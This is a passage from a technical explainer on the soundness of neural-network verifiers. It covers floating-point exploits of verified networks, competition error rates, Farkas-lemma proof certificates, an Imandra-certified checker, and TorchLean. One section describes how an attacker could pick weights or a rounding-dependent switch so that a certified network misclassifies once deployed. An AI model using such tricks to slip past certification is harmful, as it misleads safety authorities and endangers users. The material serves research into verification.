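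The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, but its developers suspect the way it exchanges data with Gurobi. The 2024 version gave no false proofs, but it doesn't support vision transformers, the networks on which the older version made most of its errors. In the 2023 competition, Marabou had also reported every property in the vision-transformer benchmark as proved. According to Zhou and colleagues, that result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

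The results for simpler networks are more encouraging. Of the 206 counterexamples, 137 were in fully connected or convolutional ReLU networks without pooling, and no verifier gave a false proof for any of them. However, the tools often gave no answer. On the convolutional networks in this group, α,β-CROWN proved at most 45 per cent of the comparison queries that had no planted counterexample, so on many of the queries that did have one, it may have avoided a false proof only because it timed out.

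### A proof about a different program

Even a verifier without bugs proves something about a mathematical description of the network, and the program that runs may not match it. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested this with MIPVerify and five methods that PyTorch can use to compute a convolution, two on a processor and three on a GPU. They took 32 handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs that MIPVerify had proved robust, and looked for counterexamples in three steps:

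- They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust.
- They used MIPVerify to find the point in the surrounding box where the correct class had the smallest lead.
- They changed the pixels of that point at random, by about 10⁻⁷ at a time, until the running program misclassified it.

This worked in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and method. Of those 82, 16 involved digits and 66 involved photographs. Winograd convolution, which is faster than the other methods but has larger rounding errors, was the method in 32 of the 82.

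Jia and Rinard deliberately searched where the margin was almost zero, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs are wrong. They also ran CROWN, the bound-propagation method behind α,β-CROWN, on the digits. It proved 29 of the 32 original images robust but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are too loose to prove such close cases, so it produced no false proofs here.

Loose bounds don't protect a verifier if the attacker also chooses the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network whose first layers contain only ReLUs that are always active. A verifier typically merges such layers into one to save time, and the merged weights give slightly different results from the running program. CROWN certified this network as robust, but Jia and Rinard found counterexamples for all five methods.

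An exact solver would not have solved this problem because, as Jia and Rinard point out, its answer would apply only to a program that also computes exactly. They knew of no deep-learning library that does. A perfect verifier would correctly prove y ≥ ½ for the network in the 32-bit example above. But an attacker could use y as a switch in a larger network that classifies normally when y = 1 and swaps the classes when y = 0. The switch would flip only on machines that add the 1 first. No verifier that assumes exact arithmetic could detect this, because the network has no fault under that assumption.

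### Wrong answers in the competition

VNN-COMP provides the best available data on how often verifiers give wrong answers on networks that were not designed to cause errors. When tools give different answers, a tool that reports SAT must provide a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it.

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues reported that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the hardware rounded differently. They therefore counted wrong answers twice. The total was 62 when they accepted only exact violations, and 495 when they also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to 10⁻⁶. The additional 433 could be violations the tools overlooked or false violations created by the tolerance, and the published totals don't show which.

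The organisers changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must now meet the query's conditions exactly. If its output misses them by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against tools that answered UNSAT.

The table combines both years. The figures for 2026 are from Ladner and colleagues, and a dash means that the tool didn't take part.

| Tool | Wrong, 2025 (exact) | Wrong, 2025 (tolerance) | Wrong, 2026 | Correct, 2026 |
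|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 0 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 | 2,637 |
| Bright | – | – | 0 | 2,048 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 | 1,776 |
| n2v | – | – | 0 | 1,677 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 | 1,558 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 | 1,551 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 | 559 |
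| Agate | – | – | 955 | 254 |

Excluding Agate, an early version of a new tool, 180 of about 24,300 answers in 2026 were wrong (0.7 per cent). Among the remaining tools, the error rate ranged from zero for five tools to 4 per cent for nnenum. NeuralSAT lost 150 points for each of its 94 errors, which together equal the points earned by 1,410 correct answers, before the organisers scaled the scores for each benchmark.

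These figures only approximate the error rate for proofs. They include SAT answers without a valid counterexample, which are much less dangerous than false proofs because anyone can check them. They also miss any false proof that no tool refutes, because the organisers accept an UNSAT answer as correct by default. This could affect many of ACT's answers about vision transformers, where only ACT claimed a proof and nobody found a counterexample. The figures don't cover Marabou.

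### What a theorem prover removes

Exact arithmetic protects the user from the attack on MIPVerify. In Imandra or Lean, ω − ω + 1 equals 1 whatever order the terms are added in, so neither prover would miss the second class.

A kernel also protects against mistakes like the one in auto_LiRPA. To use a bound for average pooling in Lean, the user has to derive it from the definition of the layer, and the kernel would reject a derivation that assumes the wrong window movement. But if the definition itself contains this assumption, Lean accepts a valid proof about the wrong layer, because the kernel cannot check whether a definition describes the intended layer.

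Imandra has no such kernel, so a bug in its simplifier or decision procedures can produce a false theorem, just as a bug in Marabou can produce a false UNSAT.

The following table compares what must be correct in each case.

| Component | Marabou alone | Proof in Imandra | Proof checked by Lean's kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import of the trained network | ONNX reader | script that writes the weights as a program | script that writes the weights as a definition |
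| Meaning of each layer | Marabou's code | the user's definitions | the user's definitions |
| Statement of the property | VNN-LIB file or Python code | theorem | theorem and the definitions it uses |
| Search for the proof | simplex, bounds and case splits | waterfall and decision procedures | need not be correct |
| Arithmetic during the proof | floating-point, so rounding must not change the answer | exact, but its code must be correct | exact, and the kernel checks it |
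| External solvers | Gurobi, in some modes | a SAT solver, if the user chooses blast | none, if the kernel checks their results |
| Logical core | no separate core | most of the prover | kernel and axioms |
| Compiler and computer that run the tool | must work correctly | must work correctly | must work correctly |
| Agreement between exact and running network | must hold closely enough | must hold closely enough | must hold closely enough, unless the theorem covers rounding |

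Lean has the advantage in the rows about search, arithmetic, external solvers and the logical core. These parts of Marabou contain complicated code that its developers keep changing for speed. Lean's kernel is much smaller, and Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so a reader can see whether someone has assumed the hard part. Marabou can reduce its trusted base by writing a certificate for a separate program to check.

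### What a theorem prover leaves

Importing the network can introduce errors in all three tools. Printing the weights can change them. For example, the 32-bit floating-point number closest to 0.1 is 13421773/2²⁷, or about 0.1000000015. If a script writes this weight into a theorem prover as "0.1", it describes a slightly different network, and the proof applies to that network. The script can avoid this by writing the exact fraction, because every finite floating-point number is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of 2. Errors in the network's structure, such as the wrong padding convention, can have much larger effects.

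The statement of the property can also be wrong. If a user stated a theorem about ACAS Xu with CheckINN's reversed rule for choosing the advisory, a kernel would still accept its proof. Contradictory input conditions are harder to notice. No input satisfies them, so every conclusion about such inputs is true, and all three tools would report success. The user can catch this by looking for an input that meets the conditions before attempting a proof.

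The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to deal with. A theorem about real numbers describes an idealised network, which the running program only approximates. Users can close or narrow this gap in several ways, each with drawbacks.

One way to guard against rounding error is to prove the property with a margin larger than any possible error. This is safe only if someone has also proved a bound on that error. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing the margin, for example by verifying a network for ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only for ε = 0.09999, because an attacker can choose weights that make the error much larger.

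Some verifiers account for rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say it does this for floating-point arithmetic, and it had no wrong answers under the exact rule in 2025 or 2026. Such bounds usually assume that the program adds up ordinary products, so they may not hold if it uses a shortcut like Winograd convolution. A theorem prover can also account for rounding if its user proves theorems about a model of 32-bit arithmetic, such as TorchLean's. The proof then depends on the order of operations, which can change with the library or GPU.

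Quantisation avoids the problem for users who can accept a slightly different network. If all weights and activations are whole numbers and none becomes too large to store, every machine gets the same result whatever order it does the additions in, so the verifier and the running program can use exactly the same arithmetic. Imandra's blast tactic accepts only such networks, which is an advantage here provided the user also deploys the quantised version.

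### Does a rare numerical error matter?

For many uses, choosing the right property matters more than avoiding rare numerical errors. Property 1 of ACAS Xu applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away. Near this value, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about a millimetre apart, far less than any realistic error in measuring the distance to another aircraft. Whether the rule should start at 17 kilometres or at 10 matters much more, and no verifier can determine this. Property 2 failed on networks whose behaviour Katz and colleagues still considered acceptable. Similarly, a proof that a road-sign classifier tolerates tiny changes to each pixel is of little use if the danger is a sign half covered in snow.

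The available data support this view for ordinary ReLU networks. Jia and Rinard had to darken images until almost no margin was left, and on simple architectures none of the verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested gave a false proof. An engineer can get most of the protection from accidents by requiring a clear margin and running a second verifier that shares no code with the first.

But programming mistakes don't have to be small. In one of the average-pooling networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the counterexamples lay on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point, more than two thousand times the distance between 32-bit numbers near 1. Errors also aren't rare when someone deliberately looks for them. A company that has to submit its network to a safety authority chooses the weights and, as Zombori and colleagues note, also controls how the network runs afterwards.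 The authority would then have to certify the running program, including its order of operations and its hardware, or accept only networks that compute with whole numbers.

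## Can a theorem prover check the answer of a dedicated verifier?

A theorem prover can check an answer from Marabou without repeating the search if Marabou writes a certificate, which it has been able to do for UNSAT answers since 2022. In 2025, Desmartin and colleagues published a certificate checker and proved in Imandra that it accepts a certificate only if the query it receives has no solution. They tested it on networks with up to 137 ReLUs. For larger networks, the certificates can be big enough to fill the computer's memory.

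### Why SAT is easy to check and UNSAT is not

Running the network once on the counterexample confirms a SAT answer, but no number of runs can confirm UNSAT.

Complexity theory gives a reason to think that this difference can't be removed. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof, meaning one whose length grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that if every UNSAT answer had a short certificate, NP and coNP would be equal, and whether they are equal is a major open problem. In the worst case, then, a certificate may have to be exponentially long.

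A long certificate can still be much easier to check than to find. During the search, Marabou chooses which ReLUs to split, performs pivots and tightens bounds, and much of this work contributes nothing to the final proof. The certificate records only the splits and, for each branch, one reason why it contains no counterexample.

### The Farkas lemma

Once Marabou has fixed enough ReLUs, it closes a branch using linear constraints alone. It records a reason based on the Farkas lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities.

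Take a system of equations p₁(x) = 0, p₂(x) = 0, … and inequalities q₁(x) ≥ 0, q₂(x) ≥ 0, …, all of them linear. Multiply each equation by any number cᵢ and each inequality by a number dⱼ that is not negative, then add everything up:

c₁p₁(x) + c₂p₂(x) + … + d₁q₁(x) + d₂q₂(x) + …

If x solves the system, every equation contributes 0 and every inequality contributes at least 0, so the sum is at least 0. If the variables cancel and leave a negative number, no solution exists. Conversely, by the Farkas lemma, whenever a linear system has no solution, some choice of multipliers makes the variables cancel and leaves a negative number. Every branch that the linear solver closes correctly therefore has such a certificate.

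We can now write a certificate for the network from the earlier example,

y = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

with inputs between 0 and 1 and the query y ≥ 4. The first ReLU is always active, so Marabou has to split only on the second.

In the active branch, y = 3x₂. We multiply the inequality 1 − x₂ ≥ 0 by 3 and use the other constraints once:

(y − 4) + 3(1 − x₂) + (3x₂ − y) = −1

If the constraints hold, the first two terms can't be negative and the third is 0, so the three terms must sum to at least 0. But their sum is −1 for any x₂ and y.

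In the inactive branch, y = 2x₁ + x₂, and the combination is

(y − 4) + 2(1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) + (2x₁ + x₂ − y) = −1.

The complete certificate is a proof tree with the split at its root and one of these combinations at each of its two leaves. To accept it, a checker has to confirm that the two branches cover every case and that both sums are negative. The check doesn't depend on how Marabou chose this ReLU or found the multipliers.

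### What Marabou writes down

In Marabou's variables z, a and s = a − z, the example has five equations:

2x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0

x₂ − x₁ − z₂ = 0

a₁ + 2a₂ − y = 0

a₁ − z₁ − s₁ = 0

a₂ − z₂ − s₂ = 0

The remaining linear constraints are lower and upper bounds on single variables. Because of this, Marabou needs to record only one multiplier per equation. These multipliers form a vector w. Adding up the multiplied equations gives a new equation c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ = 0, where v₁ to vₙ are all the variables of the query. Its left side is largest when every variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound u and every variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound l. The branch has no solution if even this largest value is negative:

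(sum of cᵢuᵢ over all positive cᵢ) + (sum of cᵢlᵢ over all negative cᵢ) < 0

For the active branch, w = (1, 2, 1, −1, −2) gives

3x₂ + s₁ + 2s₂ − y = 0.

The split sets s₂ to 0, and s₁ is 0 because the first ReLU is always active. The left side is therefore at most 3 − 4 = −1. For the inactive branch, w = (1, 0, 1, −1, 0) gives 2x₁ + x₂ + 2a₂ + s₁ − y = 0. The split sets a₂ to 0, so the left side is again at most −1.

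Without the split, interval bounds allow s₂ to be as large as 2, so the left side of the first equation could reach 3 and there would be no contradiction.

The claim that s₁ = 0 needs a separate proof because it doesn't follow from the five equations. The first equation shows that z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ is never negative, and a ReLU returns a nonnegative input unchanged. The first step is linear, but the second relies on how a ReLU works. Marabou can store such a deduction as a bound-tightening lemma, which consists of a vector for the linear step, here (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the name of a rule from a fixed list that the checker supports.

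Without this lemma, the tree would need another split, on the first ReLU, and a third leaf for the impossible case where that ReLU is inactive. Lemmas can make the tree much smaller, but each one adds a vector to the certificate.

Marabou builds the vectors while simplex runs. Every row simplex produces is a combination of the original equations, so Marabou can store the multipliers with the row. Bounds are harder to track because a single run may tighten them thousands of times, and most of the tightened bounds never contribute to a contradiction. Isac and colleagues keep two vectors per variable, one justifying its current lower bound and the other its current upper bound, instead of storing a proof for each change. When a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the difference between its two vectors is the certificate for that leaf.

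### Certificates for ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues tested this version of Marabou in 2022 on 180 queries, four properties for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of them. Their proof trees had more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per query. On average, recording the certificates made Marabou 5.7 per cent slower, and checking them took 66.5 per cent less time than solving the queries.

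The checker accepted all leaves for 97 of the 113 queries. Across the other 16, 77 leaves failed. Most of these queries had only a few failures, but one had many, possibly because its equations contain very small coefficients.

A leaf can fail the check even if the answer is right, since a rounding error may have spoilt only the multipliers. Isac and colleagues passed each of the 77 leaves to the SMT solver cvc5, which calculates exactly. It confirmed in less than 20 seconds per leaf that none of them had a solution. Its predecessor CVC4 had failed on every ACAS Xu query in the 2017 comparison, but these leaves are much easier because Marabou has already made the case splits. If the SMT solver writes a proof, the user can insert it in the tree in place of the failed vector.

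In this experiment, Isac and colleagues switched off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs. They left preprocessing on, but it runs before Marabou starts the certificate. The certificate therefore covers only the preprocessed query, and a checker can't detect an error made during preprocessing.

The checker can also make mistakes. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, it is part of Marabou, written in C++, and uses floating-point arithmetic. It never divides, which avoids some numerical errors, but addition and subtraction can still introduce rounding errors. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 comes out as about −3 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. A program that tests only whether the result is negative would accept this as a contradiction. Rounding can thus make a checker accept a bad leaf or reject a good one, and the 2022 experiment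 could reveal only wrongful rejections.

### A checker with a proof of correctness

The Imandra checker avoids rounding by calculating with exact numbers. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes an early stage of the project, and Desmartin and colleagues finished proving the checker correct two years later. They wrote it in the subset of OCaml that Imandra can both run and reason about, so the proof applies to the same program that checks the certificates.

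The program stores a proof tree as either a leaf, which holds a list of multipliers, or a node, which holds a split and two smaller trees. A split can be on a ReLU or on the range of a single variable, with one branch below some value k and the other above it. The program works through the tree from the root:

- At a ReLU split, it confirms that the three variables z, a and s belong to a ReLU in the query.
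- It calculates the new bounds for both branches itself. The inactive branch gets z ≤ 0 and a = 0, and the active branch gets z ≥ 0 and s = 0.
- It applies the same procedure to the two smaller trees.
- At a leaf, it forms the combination of constraints and accepts it only if the variables cancel and the remaining number is negative.

If a check fails, the program can report which part of the tree is at fault.

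Without the test on ReLU splits, the checker could accept a proof that misses a counterexample. Suppose a faulty certificate combined the input of the example's second ReLU with the output of the first. One branch would have z₂ ≤ 0 and a₁ = 0, and the other z₂ ≥ 0 and s₁ = 0. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives z₂ = −1 and a₁ = 2, so it belongs to neither branch. A tree with this split could close both branches even if that input were a counterexample.

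The soundness theorem covers all queries and all trees. Let A be the table of equations, l and u the bounds, C the set of ReLU constraints and T a proof tree whose dimensions match the query:

check_tree(A, u, l, C, T) = true ⇒ no v satisfies A·v = 0, l ≤ v ≤ u and every constraint in C

Imandra proves this theorem once, and to check a particular certificate the user only has to run the program.

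### Why the checker is sound

Desmartin and colleagues prove the theorem by induction on the tree.

For a leaf, they need only the easy half of the Farkas lemma, that a negative combination rules out a solution. The other half, that a combination always exists, would matter if the checker had to find the multipliers. Their proof uses two lemmas: a valid certificate has a negative value at every point, and its value at a solution can't be negative. Including auxiliary lemmas, the proof is nearly 200 lines long.

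Others had already proved the Farkas lemma in Rocq, but they used extensive matrix libraries. Desmartin and colleagues restated it using linear polynomials, which Imandra's automation handles more easily. They then had to show that the polynomials describe the same system as Marabou's table and bounds. Imandra proved this for the equations with little help. The bounds took more work because the program builds each bound's polynomial from its position in the list, but checks recursively whether a vector is within its bounds.

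For a node, they have to show that splitting loses no solutions. Two lemmas establish this:

- **Splits on a range:** if v lies within the parent's bounds, it lies within those of at least one branch, because vᵢ is either at most k or at least k.
- **Splits on a ReLU:** if v lies within the parent's bounds, a = ReLU(z) and s = a − z, then v lies within the bounds of at least one branch. If z is negative, then a = 0. Otherwise s = 0.

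A solution of the parent's query would therefore also solve one branch's query. The program has accepted both smaller trees, so by the induction hypothesis neither branch has a solution. So the parent has none either.

Imandra derived the induction scheme from the definition of check_tree without help, but the users had to supply more routine facts, for example that the lists of bounds still have the right length after a split.

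### How long checking takes

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two sets of queries, one about a network with 137 ReLUs that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and the other about a robot controller with 32 ReLUs.

| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 137 | 32 |
| UNSAT proofs from Marabou | 293 | 213 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
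| Marabou's average solving time | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average time of Marabou's own checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average time of the Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof. Imandra took nearly five times as long to check a proof as Marabou took to find it. That delay is acceptable for a network that an engineer certifies once before putting it into a machine. But Imandra was about 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on the first set and 900 times slower on the second.

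Desmartin and colleagues suggest that Imandra's time may be proportional to Marabou's solving time, whatever the size of the network, but say that this needs further study. The two benchmarks have almost the same average solving time, so they can't show whether this is true. The C++ checker took ten times as long on the robot proofs as on the collision proofs, while Imandra's average rose by only 8 per cent. Much of Imandra's time may therefore go into work that depends little on the amount of arithmetic in a proof, such as reading the file.

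Exact arithmetic and lists are both likely reasons for the slow speed. To reach the 500th entry of a list, the program steps through the 499 before it, and most entries in these vectors and polynomials are 0. Desmartin and colleagues expect a large improvement from maps, which can store only the non-zero entries and find them quickly. Their experience with ACAS Xu in CheckINN supports this, since whether a proof finished depended on how they stored the matrices.

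### What the theorem leaves out

Only proofs smaller than 5 MB were checked. This limit excluded the 17 largest collision proofs and the 33 largest robot proofs, which were probably the hardest to check because of their size.

Desmartin and colleagues also switched off Marabou's bound-tightening lemmas, which are important for larger networks. In a 2024 preprint, they had included such lemmas in the proof tree. There, a lemma is valid if its two variables belong to the same ReLU and one of the permitted rules leads from the first bound to the second. The 2025 program also contains code for these lemmas, but nobody has yet proved in Imandra that the code is sound. For now, a user who wants the full guarantee has to accept a slower search and probably a larger tree.

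The checker works for networks made of ReLUs and linear operations. Extending it to other piecewise-linear functions, such as the maximum, should be fairly simple. Marabou has to approximate the sigmoid and other smooth functions, and it doesn't produce certificates for these approximations.

The user still has to trust the step from the network to the query. The bounds l and u include ranges for the hidden neurons, computed by propagating the input ranges through the network. If one of these ranges is too narrow, the theorem still holds for the query with the wrong range, but the original network may have a counterexample. The same is true if the table A contains a wrong weight. Marabou sometimes returns UNSAT during preprocessing, and then it writes no certificate.

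The soundness theorem depends on Imandra, which has no small kernel. Desmartin and colleagues note that others could repeat the work in Isabelle, Lean or Rocq, which have small kernels.

### Proofs that fill the memory

Proofs for ACAS Xu become very large when they include bound-tightening lemmas. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) found an average of 302,021 vectors per proof, counting both leaves and lemmas. An ACAS Xu network has 605 equations in Marabou's form, 305 for the weighted sums and 300 for the differences s = a − z. If each vector has one number per equation, an average proof contains about 183 million numbers.

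Marabou keeps the proof in memory while it searches, so a large proof can exhaust the memory before the search finishes. With 16 GB of memory and a five-hour limit, the proof-producing version solved 123 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on the other 57.

Many of the stored vectors are unnecessary, because Marabou saves each lemma as soon as it deduces it, before it is clear whether any leaf will use it. Isac and colleagues therefore examine each leaf after Marabou has closed it. A leaf uses only the upper bounds of variables with positive coefficients and the lower bounds of those with negative ones. In the two-input network, both leaves use the lemma s₁ ≤ 0. A lemma that lowered the upper bound of z₁ would be useless, because z₁ has cancelled out of both equations. The method keeps the lemmas that a leaf uses and all the lemmas that those depend on, directly or indirectly.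 Once Marabou has finished a part of the tree, it deletes the other lemmas it deduced there.

A further step removes lemmas that aren't needed to keep a leaf's sum negative. In an example from the paper, the sum is −2 and a lemma contributes −1 of it. Without the lemma, the sum is still −1, so the proof doesn't need it. In our example, the lemma s₁ ≤ 0 has to stay, because interval bounds alone give s₁ ≤ 3, which would raise the sum at each leaf from −1 to 2. For each leaf, the method tries to remove the lemmas with the smallest contributions first, because this lets it remove the most lemmas.

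The table shows the average results of both steps together, for queries that every version of the method solved. The times are for Marabou's C++ checker.

| Benchmark | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s |
| Control systems (cersyve) | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Handwritten digits (CORA) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
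| Wine types (MaxLeaky) | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

The first step accounts for most of the reduction. On ACAS Xu, Marabou also did better with this step alone than with both. With the first step alone, it solved 151 of the 180 queries, including 107 UNSAT ones, timed out on the other 29 and never ran out of memory. With both steps, it solved 148 and ran out of memory on 11. The proofs in the table are smaller with both steps, but the table covers only queries that every version could handle. On the wine benchmark, where few lemmas were superfluous, minimisation saved little, and Marabou solved slightly fewer queries than without it.

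The minimiser doesn't add to the trusted base, because the checker examines the shortened proof like any other. If the minimiser deletes a lemma that a leaf needs, a correct checker rejects that leaf.

Even with these savings, certificates are available only for fairly small networks. Isac and colleagues included every competition benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scales reasonably well. There were four: ACAS Xu, cersyve, part of CORA and safeNLP. The largest of these networks, from CORA, has 1,750 ReLUs, and Marabou solved at most 122 of the 189 queries about it. Since α,β-CROWN answers most ACAS Xu queries within seconds, requiring a certificate from Marabou currently makes verification much slower.

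The gap is even wider for the Imandra checker. A 5 MB file can hold about 1,650 vectors of 605 numbers if each number takes five characters. The minimised ACAS Xu proofs contain 32 times as many vectors on average. Storing only the non-zero entries would narrow the gap, but the minimised proofs would still contain bound-tightening lemmas, which the soundness theorem doesn't cover. Isac and colleagues list certified checking of these lemmas as one of their next steps.

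### Proving a smaller network instead

Another way to get a shorter proof is to verify a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certificate with two parts. The first proves that the smaller, abstract network has no counterexample, and the second proves that any counterexample in the original would also appear in the abstract network.

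They use a method from the verifier CORA, which removes neurons with similar ranges and adds the range of their combined contribution to the next layer. In our example, we can remove the second hidden neuron. Its output lies between 0 and 1 and has the weight 2, so we replace it with an unknown number p between 0 and 2:

y = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + p

The abstract network's output is at most 3 + 2 = 5, which is enough to prove without a split that y cannot be 6 or more. The abstract network is too coarse for the query y ≥ 4, because it allows y = 4 at x₁ = x₂ = 1 with p = 1, where the original network returns 3. The verifier then has to refine the abstract network by restoring some of the removed neurons, which in this case gives back the original.

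Marabou can already handle such networks, because p can be an extra input with its own bounds. The second part of the certificate is also simple to check, because a checker only has to confirm that the remaining weights match the original weights and that the added range covers what the removed neurons can contribute.

To save time, the method produces no proofs until it finds an abstract network without counterexamples. Any verifier can do this search, even one that can't produce certificates. The proof-producing version of Marabou then has to solve only the final abstract query. Elboher and colleagues expect much smaller proofs, but they published the method as work in progress and have not measured the reduction. The benefit will depend on how many neurons the method can remove before the added ranges become too wide.

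### Certificates as a way to search faster

Certificates can also shorten the search that produces them, which offsets some of the extra computation they require. If a leaf lies below three splits but its proof vector uses bounds from only two of them, those two splits are contradictory on their own, and the verifier can skip every other branch that contains both. This is called clause learning. NeuralSAT adopted it from SAT solvers, and *PICID* (2025) bases it on the proof vectors.

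NeuralSAT already records which splits conflict. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced the tool, states that extending these records into certificates would add minimal overhead.

Certificates from tools that rely on bound propagation need more than Farkas vectors, because they must also justify each straight line that replaces a ReLU. Isac and colleagues plan to add such steps to Marabou's certificates. TorchLean brings certificates from α,β-CROWN into Lean.

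## Can a verifier be written and proved correct inside a theorem prover?

A certificate covers one answer, so a user has to check a new one for every query. The alternative is to prove the verifier itself correct, so that one proof covers every answer it gives and the user has no certificates to store. Researchers have done this in Lean and in Dafny, a language for verified programs, but only for verifiers that compute bounds and lack a search like α,β-CROWN's.

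### One proof per operation

Bound propagation suits this approach because it consists of one short rule for each kind of operation. A rule takes ranges for the inputs of an operation and returns a range for its output. Let f be the operation and F its rule. The rule is sound if, for all ranges A₁, …, Aₖ,

x₁ ∈ A₁, …, xₖ ∈ Aₖ ⇒ f(x₁, …, xₖ) ∈ F(A₁, …, Aₖ).

For a ReLU, the interval rule turns [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The rule has a one-line proof. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so l ≤ z ≤ u implies ReLU(l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ ReLU(u).

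The straight-line bounds in CROWN need a slightly longer proof. For l < 0 < u, the upper line is U(z) = u(z − l)/(u − l), and there are two cases:

- If z ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0, and U(z) is not negative because z ≥ l.
- If z ≥ 0, then U(z) − z = −l(u − z)/(u − l), which is not negative because l < 0 and z ≤ u.

The lower line αz is a valid bound whenever 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

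These proofs extend to whole networks by induction. We list the operations so that each comes after those it depends on. The inputs lie in their ranges by assumption. If all earlier values lie in their ranges, the next value does too, because the rule for its operation is sound. The output therefore lies in its range. The argument doesn't depend on the number of layers or the values of the weights, so it holds for every network built from these operations.

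The theorem doesn't guarantee tight bounds. Even a verifier that always returns "unknown" satisfies it. On the two-input network from the earlier example, an interval verifier that has been proved correct still only gets the bound y ≤ 5, so it can't show that y stays below 4.

### TorchLean's single graph

George and colleagues built such a verifier, TorchLean, in Lean. It represents a network as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges carry tensors. Each kind of node has one definition of what it computes. A tensor's shape is part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose matrix sizes don't match.

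TorchLean uses this graph to run the network, compute its gradients and bound its outputs. This rules out export errors such as the wrong padding convention, though an imported network still depends on the import script.

Two theorems cover the interval bounds. The first is that any table of ranges that follows the rules contains the true value of every node. The second is that the program that computes the ranges produces such a table. Both apply to a fixed set of supported operations. For linear bounds, George and colleagues have proved rules for some operations, and TorchLean falls back on intervals where it has no specialised rule. They have also proved that translating a user's program to the graph preserves the program's meaning, but only for a simple class of forward computations.

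The user can choose what kind of number the graph works with. Lean can prove much more about some of them than about others.

| Numbers | Behaviour | What Lean can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reals | no rounding | theorems about the idealised network, such as correct gradients |
| Ranges and linear bounds | enclose a set of values | that they contain the true value, for supported operations |
| Rounded reals (FP32) | each operation computes exactly, then rounds | limits on the total rounding error, if nothing overflows |
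| IEEE32Exec | bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, including infinities | what the model returns for core arithmetic |
| Lean's built-in Float and Float32 | fast arithmetic outside Lean's logic | nothing without extra assumptions |
| GPU code | fast routines written in CUDA | nothing without extra assumptions |

FP32 and IEEE32Exec describe the same arithmetic. FP32 makes it easy to add up rounding errors over a whole network, while IEEE32Exec is executable. George and colleagues proved that the two agree on basic operations as long as every value stays finite, so an error bound proved for FP32 also holds for an IEEE32Exec run under that condition.

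No theorem connects IEEE32Exec to an actual processor. The processor may add terms in a different order, round once after a multiplication and an addition instead of after each, or replace very small numbers with 0. A TorchLean theorem about a deployed network therefore needs an explicit assumption that the processor's arithmetic agrees with IEEE32Exec.

### Certificates from α,β-CROWN

TorchLean doesn't yet implement α,β-CROWN's full optimisation of slopes or its search over splits. An outside program can do that work and write a certificate, which mainly saves Lean the search for good slopes. For each node, the certificate gives a range, a lower and an upper linear bound, the slope α for each undecided ReLU and, optionally, a label that marks a ReLU as active, inactive or undecided. Lean recomputes every bound from those of the earlier nodes and rejects the certificate if the results don't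 match. If they do match, Lean checks that the output bounds prove the property.

The labels come from a vector named β, but unlike β in α,β-CROWN, they can't express a case split. TorchLean's checker accepts the label "active" only if the range of the ReLU's input is already nonnegative. A certificate can get the benefit of a split only by dividing the input region into smaller regions and giving bounds for each.

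For the two-input network, two boxes are enough to prove y < 4:

- For x₁ between 0 and ½, z₂ lies between −½ and 1, and the upper line gives y ≤ (2x₁ + 7x₂ + 2)/3 ≤ 10/3.
- For x₁ between ½ and 1, z₂ lies between −1 and ½, and the upper line gives y ≤ (4x₁ + 5x₂ + 2)/3 ≤ 11/3.

Lean would check both bounds and confirm that the boxes cover the whole region. This works for controllers with a few inputs, but a certificate made of input boxes would be far too large for image classifiers.

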